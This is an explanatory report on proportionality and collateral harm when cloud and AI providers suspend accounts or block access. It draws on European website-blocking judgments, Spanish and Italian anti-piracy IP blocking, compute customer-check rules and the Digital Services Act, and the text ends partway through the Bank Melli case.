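# Proportionality and collateral harm when cloud and AI providers cut off access

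## How cloud and AI providers cut off access, and how innocent users are hit

Cloud companies rent out computers over the internet, and AI companies sell the use of models that run on such computers. Either can stop serving a customer, sometimes within minutes. A cut-off is any decision by a provider to end or limit someone's access to its service, from blocking a single request to closing an account. Its target is the person, organisation or use that the provider means to stop. Many cut-offs also affect other people, and the damage to them is collateral harm. Proportionality concerns how much of that harm a provider may accept to achieve its aim.

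### The layers of the service

*Cloud services market investigation* (2025), from the CMA, the British competition regulator, defines cloud infrastructure services as those that give customers shared computing resources on demand, without having to own the hardware and software. These services, called Infrastructure as a Service, include processing, storage and networking. Platform as a Service adds tools for building and running programs, and Software as a Service is a finished product, such as email in a web browser. The GW Competition & Innovation Lab at George Washington University describes the three as layers of a "cloud stack", each resting on the one below.

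An AI model can form a further layer. Most businesses that use a large model reach it through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another, instead of running the model themselves. The customer's program sends text and a secret key to the provider's servers, which run the model and return the answer. Because the model stays on the provider's machines, the provider can end access at will. The key identifies the account that pays, but not the person who typed the question.

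A patient might ask the chat assistant on a clinic's website to move an appointment. The assistant, built by a small software firm, sends her words to an AI company's model API. The AI company runs the model on a rented cloud account, which uses chips in a data centre. A downstream user is someone who reaches a provider's service through another customer's product or account, so the patient is a downstream user of both the AI company and the cloud company. She has no contract with either and may not know that they are involved.

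Cutting off access at one layer also cuts off everything that depends on it. Lower layers can support more people, and their providers can see less of what those people do. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) rated it technically "highly feasible" for cloud companies to revoke a whole account's access, a measure already in wide use. At the time, companies could not act against only one AI model within an account unless they looked at the customer's code or data. They could probably tell from usage records that a customer was training a very large model, but not what data went into it. A cloud company that wants to stop one harmful program may therefore have to cut off the whole account.

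### The measures and who prompts them

Providers have a range of measures, which differ mainly in how much still works afterwards.

| Measure | What it stops | What it leaves running |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking a request | One request that a classifier, an automated sorting system, marks as suspect | The account; a less capable fallback model may answer instead |
| Stopping a workload | One computing job | The customer's other jobs |
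| Cutting capacity | Part of the customer's speed or volume | Everything, but more slowly or in smaller amounts |
| Suspension | All use of the account, reversibly | Nothing, until the provider lifts it |
| Termination | The contract, and possibly access to stored data | Nothing |
| Geoblocking and other group limits | Use by everyone who appears to connect from a given country, or who shares a nationality or type of owner | Service to everyone else |
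| Model withdrawal | One AI model, for all or most of its users | The provider's other models |

A good part of the appeal of suspending an account is that the provider doesn't need to know which request or job is at fault, as it would to block a request or stop a job.

The Carnegie Endowment's *Cloud Access Restrictions and Content Moderation* gives three reasons a provider may restrict access: a government's request to remove content or stop serving some entity or population, the provider's own terms of service, and its general business interests. Sanctions law belongs with the first, though it usually applies without a specific request, since the provider has to find out for itself whom it may not serve. Complaints and public pressure tend to work through the other two, when a provider discovers that a customer has broken its terms or decides that keeping the customer is bad for business.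 A provider enforcing its own terms can choose the mildest measure that will work. It has less choice under a government order, but usually still has some.

Carnegie found no settled norms for such decisions and little public information about how providers make them. Providers want to comply with legitimate government requests and stay in business in the countries concerned, but they would like governments to make requests on narrower grounds. Customers want access free from discrimination and some account of how their provider responds to government requests.

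### Four routes to collateral harm

In the simplest case, the provider identifies the wrong account. In April 2026, Anthropic's automated safeguards suspended more than 60 accounts at Belo, an Argentine financial technology firm, and cut its employees off from workflows and data, according to the OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Wrongly Suspends Fintech Firm's Accounts, Disrupting Operations* (2026). Anthropic later restored the accounts. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026), the only apparent explanation was a false positive, in which a detection system flags an innocent account as abusive.

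Suspending an account can also harm innocent people who share it, even when the provider is right about the account. When Amazon suspended the social network Parler in January 2021, the site went offline for every user, whatever they had posted. One account can also support many businesses. In May 2026, Google Cloud's suspension of the hosting company Railway caused what Khanduri and De Arkland, writing on Railway's blog, call a "platform-wide outage".

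Some cutoffs are based on a group trait, such as country, rather than on conduct. In the spring of 2026, Goldman Sachs bankers in Hong Kong lost access to Anthropic's model Claude, which they had used through the bank's internal AI platform. Goldman had consulted Anthropic and then read their contract strictly, according to The Standard's *Goldman Sachs bars Hong Kong bankers from Anthropic AI use, source says*. Anthropic's position was that it had never officially supported Claude in Hong Kong, according to Reuters' *Goldman Sachs bars Hong Kong bankers from Anthropic AI use, FT reports* (2026). The bankers lost access because of where they worked, regardless of how they had used the model. Goldman itself cut them off, which shows that a provider's regional limit can take effect through the caution of its customers.

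Withdrawing a whole product is the broadest way to cut off access. DW reported that in June 2026, Anthropic responded to a US directive to block two new models for foreign nationals by blocking them for all customers.

Only the first route, the wrong account, depends on a factual mistake. A provider with perfect detection would still harm innocent people through shared accounts, group limits and withdrawals, so better detection can only be part of a remedy. The routes also combine when a mistaken flag on a company's account cuts off every employee with a login, as happened to dozens of people at Belo.

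### The cloud company as enforcer

Researchers in AI governance have separately proposed that governments make use of providers' power to cut off access. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) addresses a gap in US export controls. The United States had restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips through the cloud. Under the paper's proposal, which borrows from banking, cloud companies would verify the identity and ownership of any customer using more than a set amount of computing power, keep records, report high-risk customers to the government, and refuse customers the rules excluded.

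Egan and Heim gave two main reasons for placing controls on cloud companies. First, nobody can recall a chip or govern its use after export, whereas a cloud company can shut off rented computing power at any stage. Second, cloud companies bill by chip-hours, so they already know how much each customer uses and can apply a threshold without reading anyone's data. Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban on Chinese cloud customers because they thought American firms would lose market share while China built its own supply of computing power or found it elsewhere.

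They deliberately kept the scheme narrow, suggesting a threshold at about the amount of computation used to train leading models of the day such as GPT-4, whose training had cost an estimated $50 million. Only a handful of models would qualify. They accepted that the threshold would miss some smaller models that already raised concerns about biochemical weapons.

Heim and colleagues then proposed a fuller role for cloud companies, which would secure AI systems, keep records, verify what customers do and, in some cases, enforce rules. An enforcing company could deny a rule-breaking customer all access and report it to the authorities. The paper also lists "less onerous" options: turning off the workload of concern, reducing the customer's computing power, or imposing a fine. A company might also restrict a suspicious workload while someone investigates, much as a bank holds a payment for review.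 Together, these measures outline a graded set of sanctions. Their weak point is the technical problem described above, since a company cannot turn off the workload of concern until it has identified it.

The proposal covers only the few large companies that develop or deploy frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, and its definition of a compute provider excludes services that offer ready-made models. The account holders at Belo and the bankers at Goldman Sachs were ordinary users of such services, so an argument for strict enforcement against a few developers with very large budgets does not automatically apply to them.

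Governments have taken up parts of the idea. In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed that cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers. If the department suspected malicious cyber activity, it could then block a customer's use of the cloud or attach conditions to it, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini explained. The proposal drew 522 comments. Akin's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* records the concern that honest developers would move to providers outside the United States. In March 2025 the proposal was still not law, according to AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill that would let the department regulate remote access to controlled technology, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026).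 The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee, where it was awaiting action, according to Latham & Watkins (2026).

Until November 2026, US export controls did not stop data centres from renting computing power to customers who could not have received the chips without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security took that view in 2009 and confirmed it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The bureau's new binding rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence from anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips knowing that they will go to a data centre that supplies large volumes of computing power to restricted companies. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such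 as China. Data centres must look into who owns their customers. Those that already serve restricted companies have 90 days to obtain a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), and the public can comment until 19 January 2027.

The customer checks proposed in 2023 have partly become law, but with a different trigger. Egan and Heim wanted to refuse large-scale computing power to companies on a government list of named entities, and expressly proposed no wider ban. The 2026 rule instead applies according to where a company or its parent has its headquarters. It uses a group trait as a proxy for conduct, though the bureau softens this by reviewing licence applications case by case and exempting commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) go much further in *Toward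 a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, proposing a worldwide "pause button" that would prevent AI training above a threshold by restricting access to computing power.

### The providers' case

Providers have reasons to cut off access before explaining why. Abuse can be automated, so a program with a valid key can keep sending requests while the provider waits for the customer to answer an email, and cutting off access after the damage is done is of little use.

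Advance warning can also help abusers, as some evidence from banking suggests. When American banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, customers began to split larger sums across accounts and days to stay below the threshold. Egan and Heim, who describe this history, think AI developers may divide up their projects in the same way. They add that customers became more evasive when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 frightened banks into reporting properly. This evidence concerns published thresholds rather than notices to individual customers, but someone who knows that a suspension is coming still has time to copy data or open another account.

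A company is generally free to choose its customers, and it sets its own terms. Heim and colleagues encourage cloud companies to add AI safety conditions to their terms and enforce them without waiting for a regulator. Customers can also spread their risk. Tom's Hardware reported that many commenters on the Belo case thought the firm should never have relied so heavily on Claude, and the outlet considered that criticism reasonable.

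Each of these arguments has limits. The need for speed justifies a suspension but not a permanent termination. The danger of tipping off an abuser is a reason to stay silent before the cutoff, but a much weaker one afterwards, when the customer can see that the account no longer works. Providers' freedom to choose their customers is easiest to defend where those customers can go elsewhere, and British cloud infrastructure offers few alternatives. The CMA's provisional findings, summarised in Lewis Silkin's *Tomorrow's outlook cloudy with a chance of savings* (2025), put Amazon's share of the market at 40–50% and Microsoft's at 30–40%.

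### The four steps of the proportionality test

Courts use a four-step test to judge measures that have a legitimate purpose but also harm bystanders. They developed it mainly in human rights cases against states, but a provider can also use it when deciding whether to cut off access. A measure must pass all four steps.

1. Legitimate aim: the measure must serve a purpose that can justify a restriction at all, such as preventing fraud or obeying the law.
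2. Suitability: there must be good reason to expect that the measure will advance that aim.
3. Necessity: no less harmful measure would achieve the aim about as well.
4. Balancing: the gain must be worth the harm that the measure does, including the harm to third parties.

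## The human rights test of proportionality and the website-blocking cases

Before a court applies the four steps, it must decide whether the measure had a basis in law. Courts have decided several of the leading European cases on blocked websites on that question. Those cases are the closest that human rights law comes to a cloud cut-off, because the authorities wanted to block one user of a shared service and blocked other users too. All of them concern states, and whether a private provider owes the same duties is a separate question.

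### From legal basis to balancing

Under the European Convention on Human Rights, a rule provides a legal basis only if people can find it and foresee, at least roughly, how it could affect them. It must also limit the discretion of the officials who apply it. A law that let a regulator block whatever it chose would fail this test, even if parliament had passed it properly.

Article 10 of the Convention, which protects freedom of expression, lists the aims that can justify a restriction. They include national security, preventing crime, protecting health and protecting the rights of others, including copyright. Governments seldom lose on this point, because almost any measure has at least one of these aims.

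Suitability is also fairly easy to satisfy. A block that determined users can evade may still pass if it deters others. But evasion reduces the block's benefit, which matters again at the final balancing step.

Necessity is harder to assess. The milder alternative is usually a little slower, more expensive or less effective, so most disputes are about whether it would work about as well. In *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury* (2013), a UK Supreme Court case about financial restrictions on an Iranian bank, Lord Reed allowed for this by asking whether a less intrusive measure was available that would not unacceptably compromise the objective.

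Balancing comes last because even the mildest effective measure may do more harm than good. At this stage, Lord Reed gave weight to the objective only "to the extent that the measure will contribute to its achievement". If a block meant to prevent terrorism takes a hobby website offline, a court has to weigh the loss of the website against the amount of terrorism that this particular block will prevent, which may be none. It is not enough that preventing terrorism is more important in general than keeping the website online.

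German courts developed this form of the test, and Canada's Supreme Court adopted a similar one in *R v Oakes* (1986). The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg instead works from the wording of the Convention. A restriction must be "prescribed by law", pursue a legitimate aim and be "necessary in a democratic society". The last phrase covers suitability, necessity and balancing together. In *Handyside v. United Kingdom* (1976), the Court held that "necessary" means less than indispensable but more than merely useful, and required a "pressing social need". It also asks whether the reasons for the restriction are relevant and sufficient, and whether the restriction is proportionate to its aim.

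The word "necessary" means different things in the two versions. In the four-step form, it means that no less harmful alternative would do. In Strasbourg, it is an overall judgement in which the existence of a milder alternative counts but does not always settle the case. When the Court upheld a British ban on political advertising in *Animal Defenders International v. United Kingdom* (2013), it said that the central question was not whether parliament could have chosen less restrictive rules. The four-step form is therefore stricter on paper. It is also more useful to someone who has to make the decision, because it requires them to identify the alternatives before weighing the competing interests.

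### Vladimir Kharitonov v. Russia

An IP address is the number by which computers find a server. Many websites can share one address, because a visitor's browser also sends the name of the site it wants, and the server uses the name to pick the right one. A network that blocks the number blocks every site behind it. Sharing is now almost universal. Habib, Singanamalla and colleagues, in *On IP Addresses as Identifiers of Internet Users and Services*, found that fewer than 0.2% of domains ending in .com, .net or .org have an address of their own, and that a few addresses each serve millions. (One of the paper's four authors works at Cloudflare, whose business depends on shared addresses.)

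Vladimir Kharitonov ran a news site from Moscow about electronic publishing. It was on a shared server at DreamHost, an American hosting company. In late December 2012, readers told him they could no longer open it. As the Strasbourg court recounts in *Vladimir Kharitonov v. Russia* (2020), Russia's drug control agency had decided to block another DreamHost-hosted site, a collection of cannabis-themed folk tales called "The Rastaman Tales". Roskomnadzor, the telecoms regulator, had put that site's IP address on its national blocking list. Kharitonov's site had the same address and stayed unreachable in Russia until March 2013.

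Kharitonov lost in the Russian courts. A district court found that Roskomnadzor had acted within its powers and to protect children, but did not consider the effect on his site. The appeal court summarily agreed. The Constitutional Court declined to take the case, adding that the fault lay with the hosting company for failing to act diligently and that he should take the matter up with the company.

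The Russian government repeated that argument in Strasbourg and made others. It said that it had warned DreamHost and waited five days, and that the block had lasted less than three months. It also argued that Kharitonov could have published on Facebook or LiveJournal in the meantime and could have looked up his site on the regulator's list.

The European Court of Human Rights rejected this reasoning and ruled unanimously for Kharitonov. The statute let the authorities block defined kinds of illegal content, and his site had none. It did not require Roskomnadzor to check whether other sites used the same IP address, or whether blocking by address was necessary. A reverse IP lookup, which is a free and common tool, would have quickly listed the other sites. Kharitonov had neither the duty nor the means to police those sites, yet his own was blocked because of what the judges called "an incidental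 connection, at the infrastructure level". A person in that position cannot foresee how the law will affect him or adjust his conduct to avoid it.

The procedure was also flawed. Nobody told Kharitonov about the block beforehand, no court or other independent body approved it, and the public register did not include the reasons for it or information on how to appeal. The Russian courts also refused to let him see the decision. They never considered the substance of his complaint, so the Court found a second violation, of the right to an effective remedy under Article 13. It awarded him €10,000 in damages and €2,000 in costs.

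The *Kharitonov* judgment sets out a standard that is relevant well beyond Russia: an agency that orders a block must ensure that it affects only the illegal material and does no arbitrary or excessive harm to anyone else. The judges did not rule on proportionality, however, because they found that the block was not prescribed by law and so had no need to ask whether it was necessary. Citing the case as proof that collateral blocking fails the balancing step therefore overstates what the court decided.

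Three of the seven judges also blamed Roskomnadzor rather than the statute, which in their view was clear enough; the regulator had gone beyond it by choosing a clumsy method. The distinction matters because fixing a faulty statute means rewriting it, while officials can change their practice immediately.

### Three errors that call for different repairs

The Court decided three related Russian cases on the same day as *Kharitonov*. Voorhoof's (2020) note on the four judgments, *ECtHR*, distinguishes collateral blocking, as in *Kharitonov*, from excessive blocking and from the wholesale blocking of media outlets.

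*Bulgakov v. Russia* (2020) concerned an excessive block. Among the many items on Yevgeniy Bulgakov's website was an electronic book that the authorities had classed as extremist. A prosecutor sued a regional internet provider rather than Bulgakov, and in April 2012 a court ordered the provider to block the site's IP address. Bulgakov found out in November 2013 and deleted the book at once. A Moscow district court then restored access, but an appeal court reversed that decision, reasoning that the original order had covered the address, not the page, so removing the page made no difference. Bulgakov compared the method to closing one hearing room by barring the main entrance to the courthouse.

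The Strasbourg judges found no legal basis for blocking the entire site, and still less for keeping it blocked once the book was gone. They also noted that the provider was a poor substitute for the owner because it knew nothing about the site and had no stake in the outcome. The Russian courts had not considered whether less intrusive means would be enough. By April 2020, a database of Russian decisions listed more than 12,000 that used the same blocking formula.

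The applicants in *OOO Flavus and Others v. Russia* owned opposition news outlets. The Prosecutor General had the outlets blocked in full for alleged extremism and calls to disorder, without identifying the offending material, so the owners did not know what to remove. In this case the Court went beyond the question of legal basis. According to Voorhoof, it found that the extremist label had no basis in fact, that the blocks served no legitimate aim and that they were not necessary in a democratic society.

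Each error needs a different remedy. Collateral blocking results from the technique, and checking who else uses the address can often prevent it. Excessive blocking targets the right person but restricts too much, and the authorities can correct it by acting only on the offending page and lifting the block once that page is gone. Better technique would not have helped the owners in *Flavus*, because the authorities blocked what they meant to block and had no justification for doing so. In the cloud, suspending a hosting company over one of its customers resembles *Kharitonov*, and closing a firm's whole account over one bad workload resembles *Bulgakov*.

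### Yıldırım and UPC Telekabel

The reasoning in the Russian cases rests heavily on *Ahmet Yıldırım v. Turkey* (2012). A Turkish criminal court had ordered a block on one site accused of insulting the memory of Atatürk. The site was on Google Sites, a free hosting service. The telecoms directorate said it could not block that site alone, and the court extended the order to all of Google Sites. Ahmet Yıldırım, a doctoral student, lost access to his academic pages. The Strasbourg court found a violation. The Turkish judges had accepted the directorate's claim that only the broad block would work, without asking whether a narrower one was possible. Necessity assessments often go wrong this way, when the people who carry out a measure report that there is no alternative and nobody with authority checks.

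In *UPC Telekabel Wien* (2014), a case before the European Union's Court of Justice, two film companies wanted an Austrian internet provider to block kino.to, a site that offered films without permission. The injunction specified the result but let the provider choose how to achieve it. The court allowed such orders if the provider's measures do not needlessly deprive users of lawful access to information, and if they prevent infringement or at least make it difficult and seriously discourage it. National law must also let internet users challenge the measures in court once the measures are known.

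Those conditions correspond fairly well to necessity and suitability. They also leave the provider facing penalties for disobeying the injunction if it blocks too little, and wronging its own customers if it blocks too much. The Strasbourg cases make the state responsible for keeping a block narrow, even when others carry it out. Under *Telekabel*, much of that responsibility passes to a company that, as the judges in *Bulgakov* remarked of Russian providers, has little reason to fight over any particular website.

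The ruling also did not prevent a foreseeable accident. Habib and colleagues recount that in 2022, Austrian internet providers acting on court orders against several pirate sites blocked a set of Cloudflare IP addresses, which cut their customers off from thousands of unrelated websites.

### Football piracy in Spain and Italy

The largest current example in Europe is the blocking of pirate football streams in Spain. In December 2024 a commercial court in Barcelona ordered Spanish internet providers to block IP addresses linked to these streams while matches are on. LaLiga, the Spanish league, and a television company in the Telefónica group had asked for the order. Many of the addresses belong to Cloudflare, which carries traffic for websites and puts thousands of them behind one address.

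The Open Observatory of Network Interference (OONI), a nonprofit that measures internet censorship, studied IP blocking in Spain during LALIGA football matches in the first half of 2026. Volunteers in Spain ran an app that tried to connect to test sites. OONI generally counted an address as blocked on a network if more than 90% of attempts in an hour failed while almost none failed from a control point in Frankfurt. It then looked up which of 9.2 million domains pointed to the blocked addresses. *Collateral Damage of IP-Based Blocking During LALIGA Football Streaming in Spain* reports that 554,507 of them, about 6%, were affected at some point. During most matches, blocking 4 to 20 addresses affected more than 400,000 domains in a single hour. One address belonging to Squarespace, a website builder, accounted for 18,592 domains. The affected sites included those of the Australian Senate,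 a court in Bergamo and several national branches of Amnesty International and UNICEF.

The total includes the pirate sites themselves, and it counts domains rather than people, so a shop that nobody in Spain visits counts as much as a hospital. Lookups began only in May, so OONI had to infer which domains the earlier blocks affected. It also could not detect blocks on addresses that no volunteer tested, so the true number may well be higher. Cloudflare paid for part of the work, and LaLiga disputes the method. Even a large error would not much change the proportion between a handful of addresses and hundreds of thousands of domains.

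Individual cases show some of the harm the blocks caused. *LaLiga bloquea durante 115 horas un negocio en Alicante* (Bustos, 2026) reports that in October 2026 a consultant in the province of Alicante had gone 115 hours without access to his business. In November the blocks reached the customer support forum of Movistar, Telefónica's own internet provider, as Van der Sar reported in *Movistar Blocks Its Own Support Forum Under LaLiga Anti-Piracy Order*.

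LaLiga has a serious case that blocking serves a legitimate aim. It puts the clubs' losses from illegal broadcasts at €600–700 million a year, and a live match is worth little once it is over, so a remedy that comes after the match is too late. A 2023 discussion paper from the EU's intellectual property office, summarised by OONI, accepts that blocking by IP address may be the only practical course when a host won't cooperate or a pirate service uses no domain name. The same paper recommends leaving out addresses known to be shared and limiting blocks to the length of the event. Most Spanish providers keep to match times, but the scheme neglects the advice on shared addresses. Pirates can also move to new addresses quickly, which reduces the benefit of blocking.

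Opponents have so far failed to stop the blocking. The Barcelona court refused in March 2025 to annul its order, and a committee of the Spanish Congress rejected a non-binding proposal against address blocking that October. On 27 November 2026 the Constitutional Court declined to hear an appeal by RootedCON, a cybersecurity association, because it saw no special constitutional significance in the case. According to Van der Sar, in *Spain's Constitutional Court Won't Hear Challenge to LaLiga's Piracy IP Blocks*, the court reportedly also declined to hear Cloudflare's appeal. It did not decide whether the blocks are lawful or proportionate. The blocks continue, and opponents may next turn to the European Court of Human Rights.

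Italy wrote its Piracy Shield system into law in 2023. Copyright holders notify the communications regulator, AGCOM, and internet providers must block the reported IP addresses and domains within 30 minutes. In *Live-Event Blocking at Scale*, Prado summarises a study that he and colleagues at the University of Twente made from a leaked copy of the secret blocking list. The list held 10,918 IP addresses and 18,849 domains in June 2025. The researchers found collateral harm to 6,712 domains, which were completely unreachable, and checked them for working websites. More than 500 had nothing to do with streaming.

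That is a far smaller number than in Spain, but Italian blocks last much longer. They stay in place almost indefinitely, and when hosting companies reassign the blocked addresses, new customers inherit the blocks. The typical affected domain stayed blocked for months, and many owners did not know. Prado argues that rights holders should pursue the streamers in court instead, since about 77% of the blocked addresses were inside the EU. This argument is unpersuasive for blocking during a live match, because no lawsuit would finish before the match ends, but it is much stronger against blocks that are still in place the following season.

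In July 2026, an administrative court in Lazio upheld AGCOM's €14 million fine against Cloudflare. The company said it would appeal, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Piracy Shield*, and complained that the scheme lets private parties block lawful content without real checks or a right of appeal. One of AGCOM's commissioners, Elisa Giomi, voted against the fine and disputes the claim that the system makes no mistakes, according to everyeye.it's *Non è vero che non sbaglia*.

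### One abusive site and 400 lawful ones

Suppose a cloud company serves 401 small websites from one address. One of them imitates a bank and steals passwords. The other 400 belong to shops, clubs and a local newspaper. The company can switch off the address in one minute, or spend ten minutes finding the fake bank and switching off only that site.

If a state agency had ordered the address blocked under a law like Russia's, the order would fail at the first step, as in *Kharitonov*. Suppose instead that a clear and limited rule allows address blocks where they are needed. Stopping fraud is a legitimate aim, and switching off the address is suitable because nobody can then reach the false bank there. But the broad block fails at necessity. The company's own server reads the name of each requested site, so it can refuse requests for the false bank and still serve the other 400 sites. This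 stops the fraud just as effectively, and saving nine minutes hardly justifies closing 400 websites.

The analysis changes if the company is abroad and doesn't answer, and the decision falls to an internet provider that can see the address but not the encrypted name of the site. The provider can't use the narrow measure, so the broad block passes the necessity step and the outcome depends on balancing. If the false bank steals €5,000 an hour and its operator will need two hours to move it elsewhere, the block can save at most €10,000. If each lawful site loses €10 an hour, the 400 together lose €4,000 an hour. After two hours the block has saved €10,000 and cost €8,000, which is just about defensible. After a day it has cost €96,000 and still saved only €10,000.

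The sums in this example are invented, but they grow the same way in other cases. The benefit of a block stops when the target moves, while the harm to the target's neighbours continues until someone lifts the block. A time limit can therefore determine whether the same measure passes the proportionality test.

### Objections to the test

Putting everything in euros was convenient. If the local newspaper had been covering an election that day, or if one of the 400 sites had been a crisis helpline, there would have been no common unit for the sum. Critics of balancing think this is the normal situation and that courts only pretend otherwise. Justice Antonin Scalia of the US Supreme Court compared balancing to judging "whether a particular line is longer than a particular rock is heavy". Others, including Jürgen Habermas, object that if judges may outweigh a right whenever the public benefit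 is large enough, it is no longer much of a right.

The German legal theorist Robert Alexy offered the best-known reply. Judges need not measure free speech and public safety in the same unit, he argued, because they can compare how badly a measure affects the one with how much it matters to the other. He scored each side as light (1), moderate (2) or serious (4), and multiplied the score by the reliability of the evidence: 1 if it is certain, ½ if it is plausible and ¼ if it is merely not evidently false. Where the two interests have equal importance in the abstract, a measure is justified if

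(gain × reliability) ÷ (harm × reliability) > 1.

For the day-long block above, the fraud is serious (4), but the assumption that the block still prevents any of it after the first two hours is weakly supported (¼). The harm to the neighbours is moderate (2) and certain (1). The result is (4 × ¼) ÷ (2 × 1) = ½, so the block fails the test.

The formula only partly answers Scalia's objection. Someone still has to decide that the harm is "moderate", and the arithmetic makes that judgment look more precise than it is. The formula is useful because it stops a grave danger from justifying a measure when there is little evidence that the measure will reduce it. A better answer, at least for cut-offs, is that many of them can be judged without weighing speech against safety. The necessity test, which the cloud company's broad block failed, compares two ways of reaching the same aim.

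Another criticism is that the test is weakest where the stakes are highest. Courts tend to accept what governments tell them about security, partly because judges cannot check secret evidence and partly because they do not want to be wrong. In *Leander v. Sweden* (1987), the European Court of Human Rights said that states have wide discretion in choosing how to protect national security. A provider acting on a government's warning could excuse its own deference in the same way.

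The record on this is mixed. After the attacks of September 2001, Britain detained foreign terrorism suspects without charge. In 2004 most of the law lords who heard the detainees' case accepted the government's view that there was an emergency, but the House of Lords still ruled against the detention by eight to one. British suspects who posed the same kind of threat remained free, so the government could hardly show that detaining the foreigners was necessary. In *Bank Mellat*, the Supreme Court quashed an order that had shut the Iranian bank out of London's financial markets, because the Treasury could not explain why it had singled out that bank when others posed a comparable risk. In both cases the judges largely deferred to the government on the size of the threat and examined whom the measure affected. But the court in *Bank Mellat* split five to four on whether the order was proportionate,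 and Lord Reed, who had set out the four-step test, was among the four who thought the order passed it.

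## Which proportionality duties bind a private provider

Human rights treaties bind states. Vladimir Kharitonov won his case against Russia at the European Court of Human Rights, but he could not have sued his web host, DreamHost, there if it had chosen to take his site down itself. A customer who loses a cloud account therefore needs another basis for a complaint against the provider.

A company can have a duty similar to proportionality through a statute, a court's review of a termination, international guidelines, or its own contract. These sources differ greatly in strength, and none gives downstream users much they could enforce themselves.

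### The Digital Services Act

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) applies to intermediary services offered to people in the EU, wherever the provider is based. Article 14(4) requires providers to act in a "diligent, objective and proportionate manner" when they enforce the restrictions in their terms, with due regard to the rights and legitimate interests of "all parties involved", including users' freedom of expression. Where the Act applies, it is the strongest of the four routes, because regulators can fine a company that breaks this rule up to 6% of its annual worldwide turnover.

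The phrase "all parties involved" in Article 14(4) is broad enough to include people who suffer collateral harm. A host that shut down 401 websites to stop one fake bank would struggle to show that it had considered the other 400. But the article only concerns restrictions on information that users provide, which in practice means rules about content. A provider that drops a customer over an unpaid bill, or refuses service to a whole country, is probably not covered.

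The service must also be an intermediary, which the European Union defines as a service that transmits other people's information, stores it briefly to speed up delivery (caching), or stores it at a customer's request (hosting). Cloud computing counts as hosting. Article 23 covers only online platforms, which are hosting services that also spread their users' information to the public, so it does not cover a cloud company that supplies the storage and computing behind someone else's website.

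| Service | Article 14(4) | Article 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Yes | No |
| Content delivery network | Yes | No |
| Web hosting and cloud infrastructure | Yes | No, where it only serves as infrastructure |
| Social network or online marketplace | Yes | Yes, unless the firm is small |
| AI model reached through an API | Unclear | Very unlikely |

"Small" here means fewer than 50 staff and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million. The exemption does not apply to very large platforms, even if they employ few people.

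Model APIs are hard to classify because a model generates a new answer instead of passing on or storing what someone else supplied. The Act classifies such services case by case, according to what they technically do. An AI company that stores customers' files may be a host for that part of its business, and a chat assistant that searches the web comes close to the definition of a search engine, which covers results "in any format". Running a model on a rented cloud does not bring the AI company's service under the Act, because a service that is not an intermediary stays outside it even if it depends on one. For a European firm in Belo's position, the cloud company two layers down might therefore owe a duty of proportionality while the AI company that suspended the firm's accounts might not.

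Article 23 is in the first place a duty to cut people off. Platforms must suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content, meaning content that a layperson can recognise as illegal without analysis. The suspension must follow a warning and last for a reasonable period. Before imposing it, the platform must examine the individual case and consider at least:

- how many illegal items the user posted in a given period;
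- what share they made up of everything the user posted;
- how serious the misuse and its consequences were;
- what the user intended, if the platform can tell.

The share of illegal items matters most for large accounts. A count alone would treat a trader with 20 counterfeit goods among 25 listings the same as a department store with 20 among 200,000, although the trader is probably a counterfeiter and the store probably has a careless supplier. Hosting companies with thousands of customers will nearly always have some abusers among them, so a cloud company that looked only at the number of complaints would end up suspending its biggest customers. Article 23 does not bind that cloud company, but it can still use the same four factors.

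None of the four listed factors concerns innocent people who depend on the account. But the list is a minimum, and platforms must also comply with Article 14(4). The Act also lets platforms set stricter rules for manifestly illegal content connected with serious crimes, such as child sexual abuse material.

Under one of the recitals (introductory passages that guide interpretation but are not binding by themselves), requests and orders should generally go to the provider that can act against the specific illegal item, to avoid affecting lawful material. On this reading, a complaint about one shop on a hosting platform should go to the platform before it goes to the cloud company whose infrastructure the platform uses.

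### Bank Melli Iran v Telekom Deutschland

The second route is through the courts. In the leading case, *Bank Melli Iran v Telekom Deutschland GmbH* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2021), an Iranian state bank (not the Bank Mellat of the British case) challenged the loss of its phone and internet connections in Germany.

Telekom supplied the connections for all of the bank's German sites, and the bank could not do business from its German branch without them. The bank had always paid on time. In 2018 the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran, and on 5 November it restored its secondary sanctions, penalties a state threatens against foreign companies that deal with its sanctions targets. The bank was on the American sanctions list. On 16 November Telekom ended all the bank's contracts with immediate effect and did the same to at least four other companies with links to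 Iran. Telekom's parent group earned about half its turnover in the United States.

A Hamburg court ordered Telekom to keep the connections open until the ordinary notice periods ran out, the last of them in January 2021. In December 2018 Telekom gave notice again, for the earliest possible date and without giving reasons. The bank argued that Telekom's only motive was to obey the American sanctions, in breach of the EU's blocking statute. This 1996 regulation forbids EU companies to comply with certain listed foreign laws, including these sanctions. A company can ask the European Commission for an exemption if disobeying the foreign law would seriously damage its interests or the EU's. Under German law, a contractual act that breaks a statutory ban is void, so if the bank was right, its contracts were still in force.

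The EU Court of Justice agreed with the bank that the ban applied even though no American authority had ordered Telekom to do anything. Sanctions of this kind work through the threat of penalties, so a ban that took effect only after an explicit order would achieve little.

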